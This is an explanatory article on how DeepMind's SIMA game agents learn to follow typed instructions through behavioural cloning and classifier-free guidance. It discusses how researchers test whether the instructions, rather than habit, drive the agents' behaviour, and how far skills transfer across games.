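# Instruction following and transfer across games in DeepMind's SIMA agents

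## What the SIMA agents are and how they learn from instructions

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a Google DeepMind project to build agents that follow instructions in 3D video games. A user types an instruction such as "go to the spaceship" or "collect wood", and the agent carries it out by pressing keys and moving the mouse. The agent receives only the typed text and the image on the screen. DeepMind published the first agent in 2024 as SIMA, which it now calls SIMA 1, and followed it with SIMA 2 in 2025.

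The most important questions about both agents are whether instructions determine what they do and whether skills from some games carry over to games they have never played. The answers depend largely on how the agents learn, especially on how people recorded the play that the agents copy.

### From high scores to instructions

DeepMind's earlier game systems played for a score or a win. Its Deep Q-Network learned 49 Atari games, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, as Moufarek and Bolton describe in *From Atari to EVE Online* (2026). SIMA follows instructions instead of maximising a score, so an agent holding an axe in a forest should act differently when told to "collect wood" than when told to "go down the hill".

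Google DeepMind presented the first SIMA agent on 13 March 2024 in *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024). The team released a technical report with it, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), and revised the report that October. They aimed to build an agent that can follow any instruction in any virtual 3D world and eventually do anything there that a person can. SIMA 1 was a modest start, trained mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, such as turning left, climbing a ladder or opening a map. Such short tasks recur across games, and a user can combine them into longer ones.

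In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) showed a SIMA agent following instructions in worlds that Genie 2, another of its systems, had generated from a single image. Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 on 13 November 2025 (Google DeepMind, *SIMA 2*, 2025), and the SIMA Team published the full report in December (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). The new agent is built around a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model of language and images, and can talk with the user about what it is doing.

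Few people outside DeepMind have used either agent. DeepMind kept SIMA 1 in a closed, controlled setting and offered SIMA 2 as a limited research preview to a small group of academics and game developers. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton still presented SIMA 2 as the current agent and announced no wider release. They described a new research partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one persistent world. The research begins in an offline copy of the game. Because access is so limited, outsiders have had little chance to try their own instructions on the agents, and the main measurements come from DeepMind.

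### The screen, the keyboard and the mouse

The core of each agent is a policy, a learned rule that turns the agent's observations and instruction into actions. In SIMA 1, pretrained vision models process the screen images. Other components combine the result with the instruction and a memory of earlier moments, and the policy then produces keyboard and mouse actions in sequences of eight. SIMA 2 receives 720p video frames and a history of earlier instructions and its own text. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses (from 96 possible keys), mouse clicks and small mouse movements.

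Both agents receive from the game only what a human player would see. They have no access to its internal state, such as a list of nearby objects or coordinates, and get no reward signal from it. Commercial games run in real time, so the world keeps changing while the agent computes its next move. To make up for this delay, Abi Raad and colleagues had to train SIMA 1 on actions shifted slightly in time relative to the images. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, described real-time play from visual input alone as "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

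Using the screen, keyboard and mouse makes the task harder, but it also makes the agent more general. The agent needs no source code or special programming interface, so researchers can connect it to a new game without designing new controls. Recordings of human play also have the same form as the agent's inputs and outputs, so researchers can use them directly for imitation learning. Imitation is especially useful here because trial-and-error learning often uses hundreds or thousands of copies of a game at once, and the team could not run that many copies of commercial games, each of which needs a graphics processor.

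### Commercial games and research environments

For SIMA 1, DeepMind worked with eight studios and nine games, most of them open-world or sandbox games in which players choose their own projects. In No Man's Sky, the player explores a galaxy of computer-generated planets, gathering materials and flying between them. Valheim is a survival game based on Norse mythology in which the player hunts animals, builds shelters and fights monsters. In Satisfactory, the player builds factories on an alien planet, working towards a space elevator. In Goat Simulator 3, the player is a goat that can headbutt, lick, climb and drive in a world with exaggerated physics. The games look very different, but nearly all of them involve navigating and handling objects.

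Commercial games have no general way to check whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, such as the team's example of making "a pile of rocks to mark this spot". Researchers have to detect success from text on the screen or pay people to watch the recordings, so DeepMind also uses environments built for research, where a program can check the true state of the world. Playhouse is a computer-generated house full of objects, Construction Lab is a place to build things from connecting blocks, and WorldLab is a simpler world of sensors, doors and physical objects. ProcTHOR, a set of generated rooms such as offices and libraries, served mainly as a source of data.

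Research environments also let designers control the scene. If the instruction is "lift the green cube", they can put other objects beside the cube and fail the agent as soon as it touches the wrong one. This kind of test is much harder to set up in a finished commercial game.

The set of environments changed between the two reports:

| Environments | Type | Role in the 2024 report | Role in the 2025 report |
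|---|---|---|---|
| Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim | Commercial games | Training | Training |
| Hydroneer (mining), Wobbly Life (odd jobs in an open world) | Commercial games | Kept out of the main agent's training | Training |
| Teardown (heists in a destructible world) | Commercial game | Training | None |
| Space Engineers (building ships and bases in space) | Commercial game | None | Training |
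| Construction Lab, Playhouse, WorldLab | Research environments | Training | Training |
| ProcTHOR | Research environment | Mainly data collection | None |
| ASKA (Viking village survival), Minecraft | Commercial games | None | Held out, with measured success rates |
| The Gunk (story-driven adventure), worlds generated by Genie 3 | Commercial game; generated worlds | None | Held out, demonstrations only |

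A held-out game is one on which the agent was not trained to act.

### Learning by copying players

Both agents first learn to imitate human players through behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the players' actions. Each training example consists of recent screen images, an instruction, and the player's key presses and mouse movements at that moment. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of log π(action | screen, instruction) over all the recorded moments, where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the player's action given the screen images and the instruction.

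This objective has no separate term for following instructions. Training makes the policy sensitive to an instruction if the words help predict the next key press, but if the image alone is enough to predict it, the policy can do just as well without them. How well the agent learns to follow instructions therefore depends on how instructions, scenes and actions are combined in the recordings, which DeepMind made in two main ways.

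In the first method, one person plays freely. According to Google DeepMind, players then watched their own recordings and wrote down instructions that would have led to what they did. These instructions are called hindsight labels. In the second method, two people share one view of the game. The "setter" watches and gives live instructions, and the "solver", who alone has the controls, carries them out. In this setter-solver data, the instruction always comes before the action.

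*SIMA 2* states that hindsight labels are "not causally tied to the player's intent", while setter-solver data links language and action more tightly. Suppose a Valheim player who is short of wood walks to the nearest tree, chops it down, and later labels the clip "chop down the tree". The label is accurate, and it helps teach the policy what chopping looks like and what sort of object counts as a tree. But the player chopped down the tree because they needed wood and the tree was nearby, not because they were following the label. If players mostly do what their surroundings suggest, the label and the scene will point to the same action across many such clips, and a policy could predict the chopping from the tree alone.

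A setter can break this pattern by telling the solver to leave the tree and climb the hill behind it, where the solver would probably not have gone unprompted. In that clip, the instruction contains information that the picture lacks, and a policy that ignores it will predict the solver's actions badly. But the setter sees the same tree and can also ask for the obvious thing, so live instructions break the pattern only when the setter asks for something the scene does not suggest.

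Behavioural cloning works the same way on both kinds of data. The training example need not record whether the instruction came before or after the action, but the order matters because it changes which instructions are paired with which scenes. This is also why hindsight labels are useful despite their weakness. Labelled free play provides varied, natural behaviour, needs one person instead of two, and still connects words to what they refer to. Together, the two methods supplied most of SIMA 2's training data.

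The team added some recordings in which players received a fixed instruction, such as "Craft a stone axe", at a prepared point in a game. In these recordings too, players received the instruction before they acted. The team then cut most of the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each, and used Gemini models to write additional labels for the recorded play.

### The knife, the board and the carrot

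Abi Raad and colleagues illustrate the central problem with an agent that faces a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, and is told to cut the carrot on the board. If it does, that is good evidence that it can handle a knife, but little evidence that the instruction influenced it. The objects alone make the task obvious, so an agent with no instruction might have done the same. The team therefore tests agents in scenes that allow many different actions, and ideally gives several different instructions from the same starting state.

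The carrot test does not establish instruction grounding, which means linking the words of an instruction to the right objects and actions in the scene the agent sees. A grounded agent connects "carrot" with the carrot and "cut" with using the knife, and would do something else if instructed to move the board.

Language conditionality is easier to measure. It is the degree to which the agent's behavior changes when the instruction changes but the scene stays the same. In the notation above, it is how much π(action | screen, "cut the carrot") differs from π(action | screen, "move the board"). An agent that does the same thing in both cases has not grounded the difference between the two instructions. But a large difference does not prove grounding, because an agent could respond strongly to the instruction and still misunderstand it, for example by moving the knife whenever it was told to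 move the board.

The carrot scene draws on the agent's behavioural prior, which is what it tends to do in a scene regardless of instructions. Any competent player has such habits, like walking around obstacles and picking up useful things. But a strong prior can be mistaken for obedience when the task is the usual one for the scene. Google DeepMind tested an agent that had a behavioural prior but no instruction grounding, because it had never received any language, and found its behaviour "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, a common activity in the games, instead of walking to where it was supposed to go.

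Zero-shot transfer, which means success in a held-out game with no training in it, can also occur without grounding. Suppose an agent has learned from several survival games to walk up to trees and hit them. If it is placed in front of a tree in a new survival game and told to "gather wood", it may succeed only because it has carried over the habit of hitting trees. Conversely, an agent might connect "wood" with trees in its training games but fail in a new one because the trees look different or another key swings the axe. A success rate in a held-out game therefore measures transfer, but it supports a conclusion about instructions only if the testers also know how often the agent would succeed there without them.

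## SIMA 1 with and without its instructions

To find out how often SIMA 1 would succeed by habit alone, Abi Raad and colleagues compared it with an agent that received no language in training or testing. Both agents learned from the same players in the same environments and took the same tests. The difference between their success rates shows how much the instructions contribute, as long as the tests do not count sensible play unrelated to the instruction as success.

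### From the screen to the keyboard

SIMA 1 processes the screen with two existing vision models. SPARC had learned to match details of images with text, and Phenaki had learned to predict video. The team trained both further on game recordings, SPARC by copying the players' actions and Phenaki by predicting how the video continues. While playing, SIMA 1 uses only Phenaki's internal representation of the scene and never generates video. In early experiments each model helped in ways the other did not, so the team kept both.

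A separate language encoder turns the instruction into numbers that the rest of the network can use. This encoder had no pretraining and learned only from the text in the game recordings. SIMA 1 could therefore follow instructions only within the vocabulary of that text, as *SIMA 2* points out.

SIMA 1's design builds on earlier DeepMind agents that also learned language from scratch, in a simulated house or a single room, and their results suggest how much this limit matters. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues found that their agent could not handle a new noun or verb without further training. It needed up to 12 hours of new human play to learn to deal with a drum, and about one hour to learn "clear", as in clearing a table. New combinations of familiar words were much easier. For *Imitating Interactive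 Intelligence* (2020), the researchers removed every orange duck from the training data but kept other orange objects and other ducks. When asked to lift an orange duck in a room that also held ducks of other colours, the agent did almost as well as one that had trained with orange ducks.

In SIMA 1, transformer networks combine the two image representations, the instruction and the memory into a single description of the current situation, which the policy uses to produce its next eight actions. Abramson and colleagues had already used blocks of eight actions. Their agent acted 15 times a second but received a new image only about every half second, which clearly improved its performance. They were unsure why, but one of their suggestions is that images half a second apart look more different, so the agent is less often trained to respond to nearly identical images with different actions.

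SIMA 1 also learned to predict whether it had completed its goal. That is hard to predict without information about the goal, so this training task may have helped the network learn to use the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the task's effect. Because SIMA 1 trained mostly on ten-second tasks, the results below don't show whether it could follow an instruction for several minutes.

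### Tests designed to defeat habit

The evaluation covers 1,485 tasks in three research environments and four commercial games. Each task combines a starting point with an instruction, and the tasks fall into nine skill categories, including movement, navigation and resource gathering. To write tasks for the games, the team started with a list of common English verbs and added verbs that had come up during play. Some instructions are as simple as "turn left", while others, such as "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", require knowledge of the game or the world in general.

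To make successes like the cut carrot rare, the team ideally gives the agent several instructions from the same starting state, because one habitual response cannot satisfy them all. Many tasks in the research environments also include distractor objects, and the agent fails if it touches one, even if it would have reached the right object a moment later. In other tasks, the agent gets a new instruction while it is still carrying out the previous one and has to switch. For recordings of commercial games, the team told its human judges to fail any agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

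The team used a program to score success in the research environments. In some commercial games, mainly No Man's Sky and Valheim, it used software that reads the on-screen text shown when the player has, for example, mined carbon or used a workbench. Human judges scored all other tasks. Usually five judges rated each recording, and each had played the game for at least 16 hours.

On-screen text is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the agent followed the instruction. A player who picks up wood sees the same message whether they were following an instruction or just passing by. A detour also does not count against the agent unless the test checks which keys it pressed. The SIMA Team later made this kind of scoring stricter. *SIMA 2* describes tests in which, where possible, the text has to stay on screen for several seconds, so that an agent gets credit for stopping when the task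 is done.

Abi Raad and colleagues break their results down by environment, skill and comparison agent. SIMA 1 did best in Playhouse and WorldLab, the simpler research environments, and worse in Construction Lab and the commercial games. It had the most trouble with skills that need precise movement or spatial understanding, such as combat, tool use and building. The researchers do not give separate success rates for tasks with distractors, tasks with a change of instruction, or different instructions from the same starting state, or say how many attempts judges marked as failures because of irrelevant actions. The averages include all of these cases.

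### The no-language agent

The no-language agent had only the images and its memory of earlier ones, so it learned the players' habits and can succeed wherever those habits are enough. This makes it a more demanding comparison than an agent that pressed random keys, which would fail almost everything and make any competent player appear to follow instructions.

The no-language agent's habits were rarely enough to complete a task. Google DeepMind's announcement gives scores relative to agents that each trained in only one environment, with their average set at 100. SIMA 1 scored about 165 and the no-language agent just above 30, less than a fifth as much. Part of SIMA 1's lead may come from a setting that amplifies the instruction's effect during play. But the no-language agent also did significantly worse than a version of SIMA 1 without that setting.

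The team checked whether the difference was due to chance using permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle which score belongs to which agent and count how often the shuffled scores produce a gap as large as the real one. For the no-language agent, this happened less than once in a thousand shuffles in every test. Replacing the pretrained vision models with a network trained from scratch also made SIMA 1 worse overall, but the difference was statistically significant (p below 0.05) in only four of the seven environments.

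The comparison has two minor technical weaknesses. First, the team trained SIMA 1 three times from different random starting points but trained the no-language agent only once. It is therefore unclear how much another training run might have changed the result, although a gap this large is unlikely to disappear. Second, removing the text input makes the network smaller, which could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to instructions. Abramson and colleagues raised this problem for their own agent, but it kept 56 million of its 57 million parameters.

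Abi Raad and colleagues draw two conclusions: SIMA 1 uses language, and the tests are good at detecting whether it does. The second conclusion matters because the same kind of comparison can give very different results on different tasks. The researchers behind *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* also trained a no-language agent, and their success rates on three simple tasks show the problem:

| Task | Cloned agent without language | Cloned agent with language | Best agent | Human players |
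|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go near a named object | 19% | 35% | 69% | 84% |
| Lift a named object | 4% | 13% | 79% | 93% |
| Put one named object near another | 12% | 14% | 37% | 65% |

In the lifting task, picking up the wrong object ends the episode with a score of zero, so an agent that grabs objects at random nearly always fails. In the third task, the agent may move anything, and it succeeds if the two named objects are within a metre of each other at any point in two minutes, so moving objects aimlessly sometimes works. On this third task, the cloned agent with language did no better than the one without it, allowing for measurement error. The distractor rule in SIMA 1's research environments works like the lifting task's rule, which is one reason to take SIMA 1's no-language result seriously.

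Another experiment in the same work shows that an agent can receive an instruction and still make little use of it. The researchers collected about 40,000 recordings of people who had been told which object to put on a bed, and trained an agent on the recordings using only behavioural cloning. Judging by its success rate, the agent learned to put things on the bed but chose them at random. It did much better when the researchers also trained it to recognise whether an instruction and an image came from the same recording, and which coloured objects were in view. SIMA 1 might therefore have ignored its instructions too, but the no-language comparison is evidence that it did not.

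### Expert players in No Man's Sky

Abi Raad and colleagues also compared SIMA 1 with people on an additional set of No Man's Sky tasks, from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The people were experienced players who had helped record the training data. The same judges scored all the recordings and were not told that some showed human play. The players succeeded on 60% of the tasks, SIMA 1 on 34% and the no-language agent on 11%.

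In this game, the no-language agent succeeded 11% of the time through habit alone, since almost any player will eventually do things like walk forward. SIMA 1 succeeded about three times as often, and its 23-point lead is nearly half the gap between the no-language agent and the experts.

Experts failed four tasks in ten, even though some of the tasks were simple. Some of these failures seem to result from the rule against irrelevant actions. One player, told to "recharge the mining beam", first opened the starship menu. Another, told to "mine oxygen", scanned and then switched to analysis mode before mining. Both presumably understood the instruction but failed because of their playing habits. Judges also disagreed about some ambiguous tasks, so even perfect play might not have scored 100%.

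The experts' 60% therefore reflects how strict the marking was more than how well people understand instructions. It is also hard to say why SIMA 1 scored 26 points lower, because a success rate doesn't distinguish between misunderstanding an instruction and carrying it out badly. An agent that fails to identify a new animal with the visor may not have connected "analysis visor" with the right tool, or it may have chosen the right tool and aimed badly.

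### What an instruction is worth in training

The instruction can improve a cloned policy's predictions only up to a limit, which depends on how predictable the instruction is from the scene.

The usual measure of a prediction's quality is its log loss, −log₂ of the probability that the policy gave to the action the player took. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/10 gives about 3.3 bits. Behavioural cloning maximises the sum of log probabilities, which is the same as minimising the average loss.

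A policy that sees only the scene does best if it predicts each action exactly as often as players took it in that scene. Its average loss is then the entropy H(action | scene), which measures how uncertain the action remains once the scene is known. A policy that also uses the instruction can reduce its loss to H(action | scene, instruction). The difference between them is the most that the instruction can save:

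I(action; instruction | scene) = H(action | scene) − H(action | scene, instruction)

This quantity is called conditional mutual information. It is symmetrical, so the action and the instruction can change places:

I(action; instruction | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | scene, action)

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the limit:

I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

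So if the instruction is easy to guess from the scene, reading it can save very little. The "scene" in this formula includes everything the policy receives except the instruction, including its memory of earlier images.

Suppose the training data contains 100 recordings of the knife, the board and the carrot. The instruction is "cut the carrot" in 90 of them and "move the board" in the other 10, and the players always follow it. A policy that ignores the instruction will predict cutting with probability 0.9. Its loss is 0.15 bits on each cutting recording and 3.32 bits on each of the others, an average of 0.47 bits. A policy that uses the instruction can reduce the loss to zero, so the instruction can lower the average loss by at most 0.47 bits. With four equally common instructions, each calling for a different action, it could lower the loss by up to 2 bits.

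The table extends the example on the assumption that each instruction calls for a different action and that the scene-only policy chooses each action as often as players did in the training data.

| How often each instruction occurs in the scene | Most that the instruction can save | Scene-only success on the same mix of instructions | Scene-only success on the rarest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
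| 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 98% | 1% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 82% | 10% |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| Four at 25% each | 2 bits | 25% | 25% |

In the top row, a policy can ignore the instruction and still do almost as well in training. It would also pass 98% of tests that used the same mix of instructions, failing only when someone asked for the unusual action, so it helps to test several instructions equally often from one starting state.

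Robotics researchers have used the same limit to explain why some robots controlled by vision-language-action models ignore their instructions. These models are pretrained on images and text, then trained further to output actions. If the uncertainty about the instruction is at most a small number ε, a scene-only policy can get within ε of the best possible loss. *LangForce* (2026) calls the result a "vision shortcut", in which the policy chooses its action from the scene alone because the scene usually revealed the task in training.

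*LangForce* considers the extreme case in which the scene completely determines the instruction. A policy that follows the instruction and one that ignores it then have the same loss, so cloning on those scenes gives no reason to prefer the first. It is less clear what happens when the instruction is only fairly predictable, because using it still gives the lowest loss. Showing that training will miss this solution requires a further argument. *APT* (2026) argues that a scene-only policy is simpler and that training therefore tends towards it, at least when the action-producing part of the model starts from random values. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) goes further and concludes that the final model ignores language.

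That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. A network uses the same weights in every scene, so it might learn what "board" means in scenes where instructions vary and apply the word in a kitchen where instructions rarely vary. SIMA 1's large lead over the no-language agent shows that cloning across many environments can produce a policy that uses its instructions. But varied instructions do not guarantee that result. In the bed experiment, the agent could not tell from the scene which object to fetch, so the instruction was informative, yet cloning alone still failed to make the agent use it.

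### Why the training loss reveals so little

Part of the difficulty is that an instruction often matters only for a moment. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the DeepMind team that built the earlier agents, gives the example of a T-shaped maze. The only important action comes at the junction, so getting it right barely changes the average loss. Suppose a run through the maze takes 100 steps, and "go left" and "go right" are equally common. Using the instruction lowers the loss by 1 bit at the junction and has no effect elsewhere, which averages 0.01 bits per step. But a policy that ignores the instruction will go the wrong way half the time.

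Real recordings contain many uninformative moments of this kind. In Abramson and colleagues' data, players were idle 69% of the time on average. Correctly predicting that a player will do nothing counts as much towards the loss as correctly predicting which object they will grab.

Memory probably makes the problem worse. Once a player has taken a few steps towards a hill, the recent images show where they are going, and a policy with a memory can predict the next steps by continuing in the same direction. The instruction is most useful at the start of the recording, before the player's movement reveals the task. When SIMA 1 is tested, it has no player to follow and has to take the first steps itself. If it sets off in the wrong direction, its memory will contain those wrong steps.

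All this makes the training loss a poor guide to whether an agent follows instructions, so researchers have to let the agent act to find out. Abi Raad and colleagues found that SIMA 1's ability to predict recorded actions was at best weakly related to its success in the games, except for the most basic skills. They also tried showing the agent a still image with a command such as "jump" and checking which key it pressed. This was quick and gave a useful early signal, but it did not reliably predict success on longer tasks. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the agents that were best at carrying out tasks were worse at predicting human actions than agents trained only to copy those actions.

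### When the scene suggests something else

In the no-language comparison, the agents do act, and instructions help SIMA 1 on average. This does not show that SIMA 1 follows an instruction when the scene strongly suggests a different action.

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the scene leaves several options open in 80 tasks and strongly suggests an action the agent has not been asked to perform in the other 20. One agent follows instructions only when the scene leaves the choice open, and succeeds in 40 of the 80 open tasks and none of the other 20. A second agent is less skilled but follows instructions more consistently, and succeeds in 32 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. Both have a success rate of 40%. If an agent without language input scores 10%, both beat it by the same margin, and a significance test may well show that both use language. But only the second agent ever follows an instruction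 when the scene suggests a different action, for example by ignoring a tree when told to climb the hill behind it.

The 20 difficult tasks are also the most informative. A no-language agent will nearly always fail them because its habits lead it to the wrong action, so even a modest success rate would be good evidence that an agent follows instructions. Averaging over all tasks hides this evidence.

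Research on robots suggests that this kind of uneven instruction following is possible. *ReSteer* (2026) uses conditional mutual information to measure how strongly a robot policy's actions depend on its instruction at each point in a task. The policies respond to language at some points but hardly at all at others, which the paper calls "instruction-blind" states. *ReSteer* cautions that a high value on this or any other measure of language conditionality does not prove that the policy understands its instructions.

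A direct test would start the agent from the same state several times, sometimes asking for the obvious action and sometimes for another feasible one, and report the results separately. It would also record how often the agent performed the obvious action when told to do something else. Robotics researchers have run tests like this. For SIMA 1, the closest equivalent is the set of tasks in which a new instruction interrupts the previous one. When the new instruction arrives, the scene and the agent's memory are still consistent with the old goal, so only the instruction indicates the new one. Abi Raad and colleagues used these tasks but averaged the results with those of other tasks in the research environments.

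## Strengthening the instruction when SIMA 1 runs

After cloning, the instruction can shift the policy's action scores in the right direction but not far enough to change what the agent does. To compensate for this during play, SIMA 1 uses classifier-free guidance, the setting mentioned above that amplifies the instruction's effect. Without changing the policy, the agent runs it twice at each step on the same images, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two results.

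The policy gives each possible action a score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so that actions with higher scores become more likely. Abi Raad and colleagues adjust the scores before this conversion:

guided = with + λ(with − without)

"With" is an action's score when the policy receives the instruction, and "without" is its score when the policy does not. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the adjustment, and at λ = 0 the agent uses its ordinary policy.

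The same network produces both sets of scores, with and without the instruction, whereas the no-language agent was a separate network that never received any text.

### A tree on the way to the ship

Suppose a player tells the agent "go to the ship" while a tree stands in front of the agent. In this simplified example, the agent can only chop the tree or walk to the ship, and the scores are invented.

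| Policy | Score for chopping | Score for walking | Chance of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 2.5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| With the instruction (λ = 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Guided, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 77% |
| Guided, λ = 2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 94% |

Even without guidance, the instruction more than triples the chance of walking. But chopping is still more likely, so an observer would often see the agent attack the tree and might conclude that it had ignored the instruction. At λ = 1, the score for chopping becomes 2.0 + (2.0 − 2.5) = 1.5 and the score for walking becomes 1.6 + (1.6 − 0.5) = 2.7, so walking is now more likely.

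The same calculation in probabilities shows which actions guidance favours. It multiplies each action's ordinary probability by

(probability with the instruction ÷ probability without it)^λ

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the ratio is about 3.4 for walking and 0.7 for chopping. If the run without the instruction reflects what players do on average across all instructions, Bayes' rule gives this ratio another meaning: it is how much more likely the instruction becomes once an observer has seen the action. Players chop trees under many different instructions, so chopping says little about which one they received. Walking past the tree towards the ship is much more revealing. Guidance therefore favours actions from which someone could guess the instruction. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the training data, is the conditional mutual information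 from the previous section.

Too much guidance can do harm by overriding useful habits. Suppose a rock blocks the way to the ship. Stepping around it scores 3.0 with or without the instruction, while walking straight ahead scores 2.0 with the instruction and 1.0 without it, so the ordinary policy would probably step around the rock. At λ = 2, stepping around still scores 3.0, but walking straight ahead scores 4.0, so the agent will probably walk into the rock.

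### From images to Minecraft

Guidance comes from image generation. Ho and Salimans (2022) developed it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* for models that generate images of a requested category, such as a breed of dog. An earlier method steered the image generator with a separate classifier, which had to be trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier by training one network to generate images both with and without a label, deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. Deleting it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while 50% worked worse.

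Stronger guidance made individual images easier to recognise but less varied. In one set of experiments on small images, a standard score for recognisability rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at a strength of 4, the highest tested. By another measure, the images as a whole most closely resembled real ones at a strength of 0.1, and the resemblance steadily weakened beyond that. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the same trade-off but uses a different scale, on which zero means the label has no effect, equivalent to λ = −1 in SIMA 1's formula.

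In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) applied guidance to an agent that plays Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse. They took the model from *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which had learned to play by imitating 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, and trained it further on about a month of recorded play. For each stretch of play, a program took a short clip from the end, at most about ten seconds ahead, and gave the policy a numerical summary of that clip as its goal. These goals work like hindsight labels, except that a program produces them and they are summaries of video rather than words. A second, smaller model converts a typed instruction into the same kind of summary.

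Even after this training, the policy often ignored its goal and did what it would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues note that the VPT researchers had seen the same thing when they gave their model text. To make guidance possible, Lifshitz's team hid the goal from the policy 10% of the time during training, then used the same formula as SIMA 1. With λ tuned for each task, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did at λ = 0. It travelled only 1.7 times as far, perhaps because it already ran around and explored by default. For dirt and wood, the best values of λ were between about 5 and 7, and performance fell at higher values.

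The comparison with λ = 0 may slightly overstate the benefit of guidance, because the policy trained for guidance had spent a tenth of its training without a goal. In a separate experiment, Lifshitz and colleagues also trained a policy that always received its goal, and it did slightly better on some measures than the policy trained for guidance did at λ = 0. With λ = 3, however, the policy trained for guidance collected two to three times as many items as the policy that always received its goal, though it travelled about the same distance.

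Lifshitz and colleagues also counted items unrelated to the guided agent's goal. When asked to break a flower, for example, the agent collected fewer logs than the original VPT model did with no goal. The agent was therefore suppressing a habit as well as doing more of what it was asked. This is close to the test missing for SIMA 1, in which the instruction calls for something other than the agent's usual behaviour. But Lifshitz and colleagues ran this check only with strong guidance, so it does not show how much of the suppression the policy had learned in training.

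### SIMA 1 without guidance

Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA 1 with and without guidance in Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab, the three research environments in their evaluation. Without guidance, the agent did noticeably worse, but still significantly better than the no-language agent. It had therefore learned to use instructions during training, and guidance strengthened their effect.

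This result affects how to read the other comparisons between SIMA 1 and the no-language agent. SIMA 1 learned from instructions and also uses guidance to amplify them during play. The no-language agent cannot use guidance, because it has no instruction to include or leave out. The performance gap between the two agents therefore combines the effect of cloning with instructions and the effect of guidance. In the research environments, the results for SIMA 1 without guidance separate these effects.

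There is no such comparison for the commercial games, so nobody outside the team can tell how much of SIMA 1's lead in them would remain at λ = 0. Results from the research environments are not a reliable substitute, because the scenes are simpler and many of the tasks include distractor objects. Guidance might matter more in a game where players have strong habits, such as gathering whatever is nearby, or less if the agent fails mainly because it cannot aim or navigate a menu.

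Abi Raad and colleagues also do not report the value of λ they used. A value of 0.5 would suggest that the instruction needed only slight strengthening, while a value of 6 would suggest that the ordinary policy's actions depended little on the instruction.

### A weak instruction or ordinary tuning?

The benefit of guidance could mean that cloning left the policy too weakly influenced by the instruction. In the recordings, players mostly did what their instructions described, so a policy that copied them perfectly would also follow instructions without guidance. A real policy might fall short because the scene usually reveals the task, so using the words does little to improve its predictions during training.

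However, a perfect copy of the players would still fail some of the tests, because the tests are stricter than ordinary play. In No Man's Sky, even the experts failed some tasks by making detours, such as opening the starship menu first, and a policy that imitated human play well would make them too. Guidance makes such detours less likely if players also make them under many other instructions. It can therefore raise the success rate of a policy that has already learned everything the recordings could teach it about instructions.

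Results from image generation support this more modest explanation. Ho and Salimans's model produced images that closely resembled real ones even without guidance, and guidance still made them much easier to recognise. Improvement under guidance therefore doesn't prove that a model was making too little use of its label or instruction.

STEVE-1 is a clearer case of a weak instruction, since the agent fell back on habitual behavior unless λ was high. But its training strongly favored that behavior. The original model had learned from an enormous amount of play before it received any of these goals, and the later training added only about 1% more compute. SIMA 1's policy learned from recordings with instructions throughout, so STEVE-1's best values of λ are a poor guide to how much SIMA 1's instructions needed strengthening.

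The evidence suggests that cloning taught SIMA 1's policy to use instructions, but gave them less influence over its actions than would score best on the tests. We don't know how much of that shortfall comes from weak learning and how much from strict scoring. Separate results for tasks where the scene suggests a different action from the instruction would help settle this, because guidance should help most on those tasks if the instruction's influence was too weak.

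Guidance also produces useful data for such a study without extra computation. At every step, it calculates how much the instruction changes the score of each action, which directly measures language conditionality. A log of these differences would show when the instruction had almost no effect and the agent was acting on the scene alone.

### What guidance cannot add

Guidance amplifies whatever effect the instruction has, whether or not that effect is correct. Suppose the agent has wrongly learned that "ship" means a large metal container, and it is told to go to the ship when both a container and a ship are in view. The instruction raises the score for walking to the container from 1.0 to 2.0 and leaves the score for walking to the ship at 0.5. If these are the only two options, guidance lowers the chance of choosing the ship from 18% at λ = 0 to 8% at λ = 1.

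STEVE-1 made mistakes of this kind even with guidance. When Lifshitz and colleagues showed it a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. They relate this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The agent had learned to punch an animal but not to choose the right one, and amplifying the goal would not teach it to. Such mistakes became less common when Lifshitz and colleagues trained the agent on more data.

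Guidance can't help with a word that has no effect on the policy. If the scores are the same with and without the instruction, multiplying their difference by a larger λ still gives zero. In practice, an unfamiliar word may shift the scores arbitrarily, and guidance will then amplify that shift. This matters for SIMA 1 because it learned all its language from the text in its game recordings.

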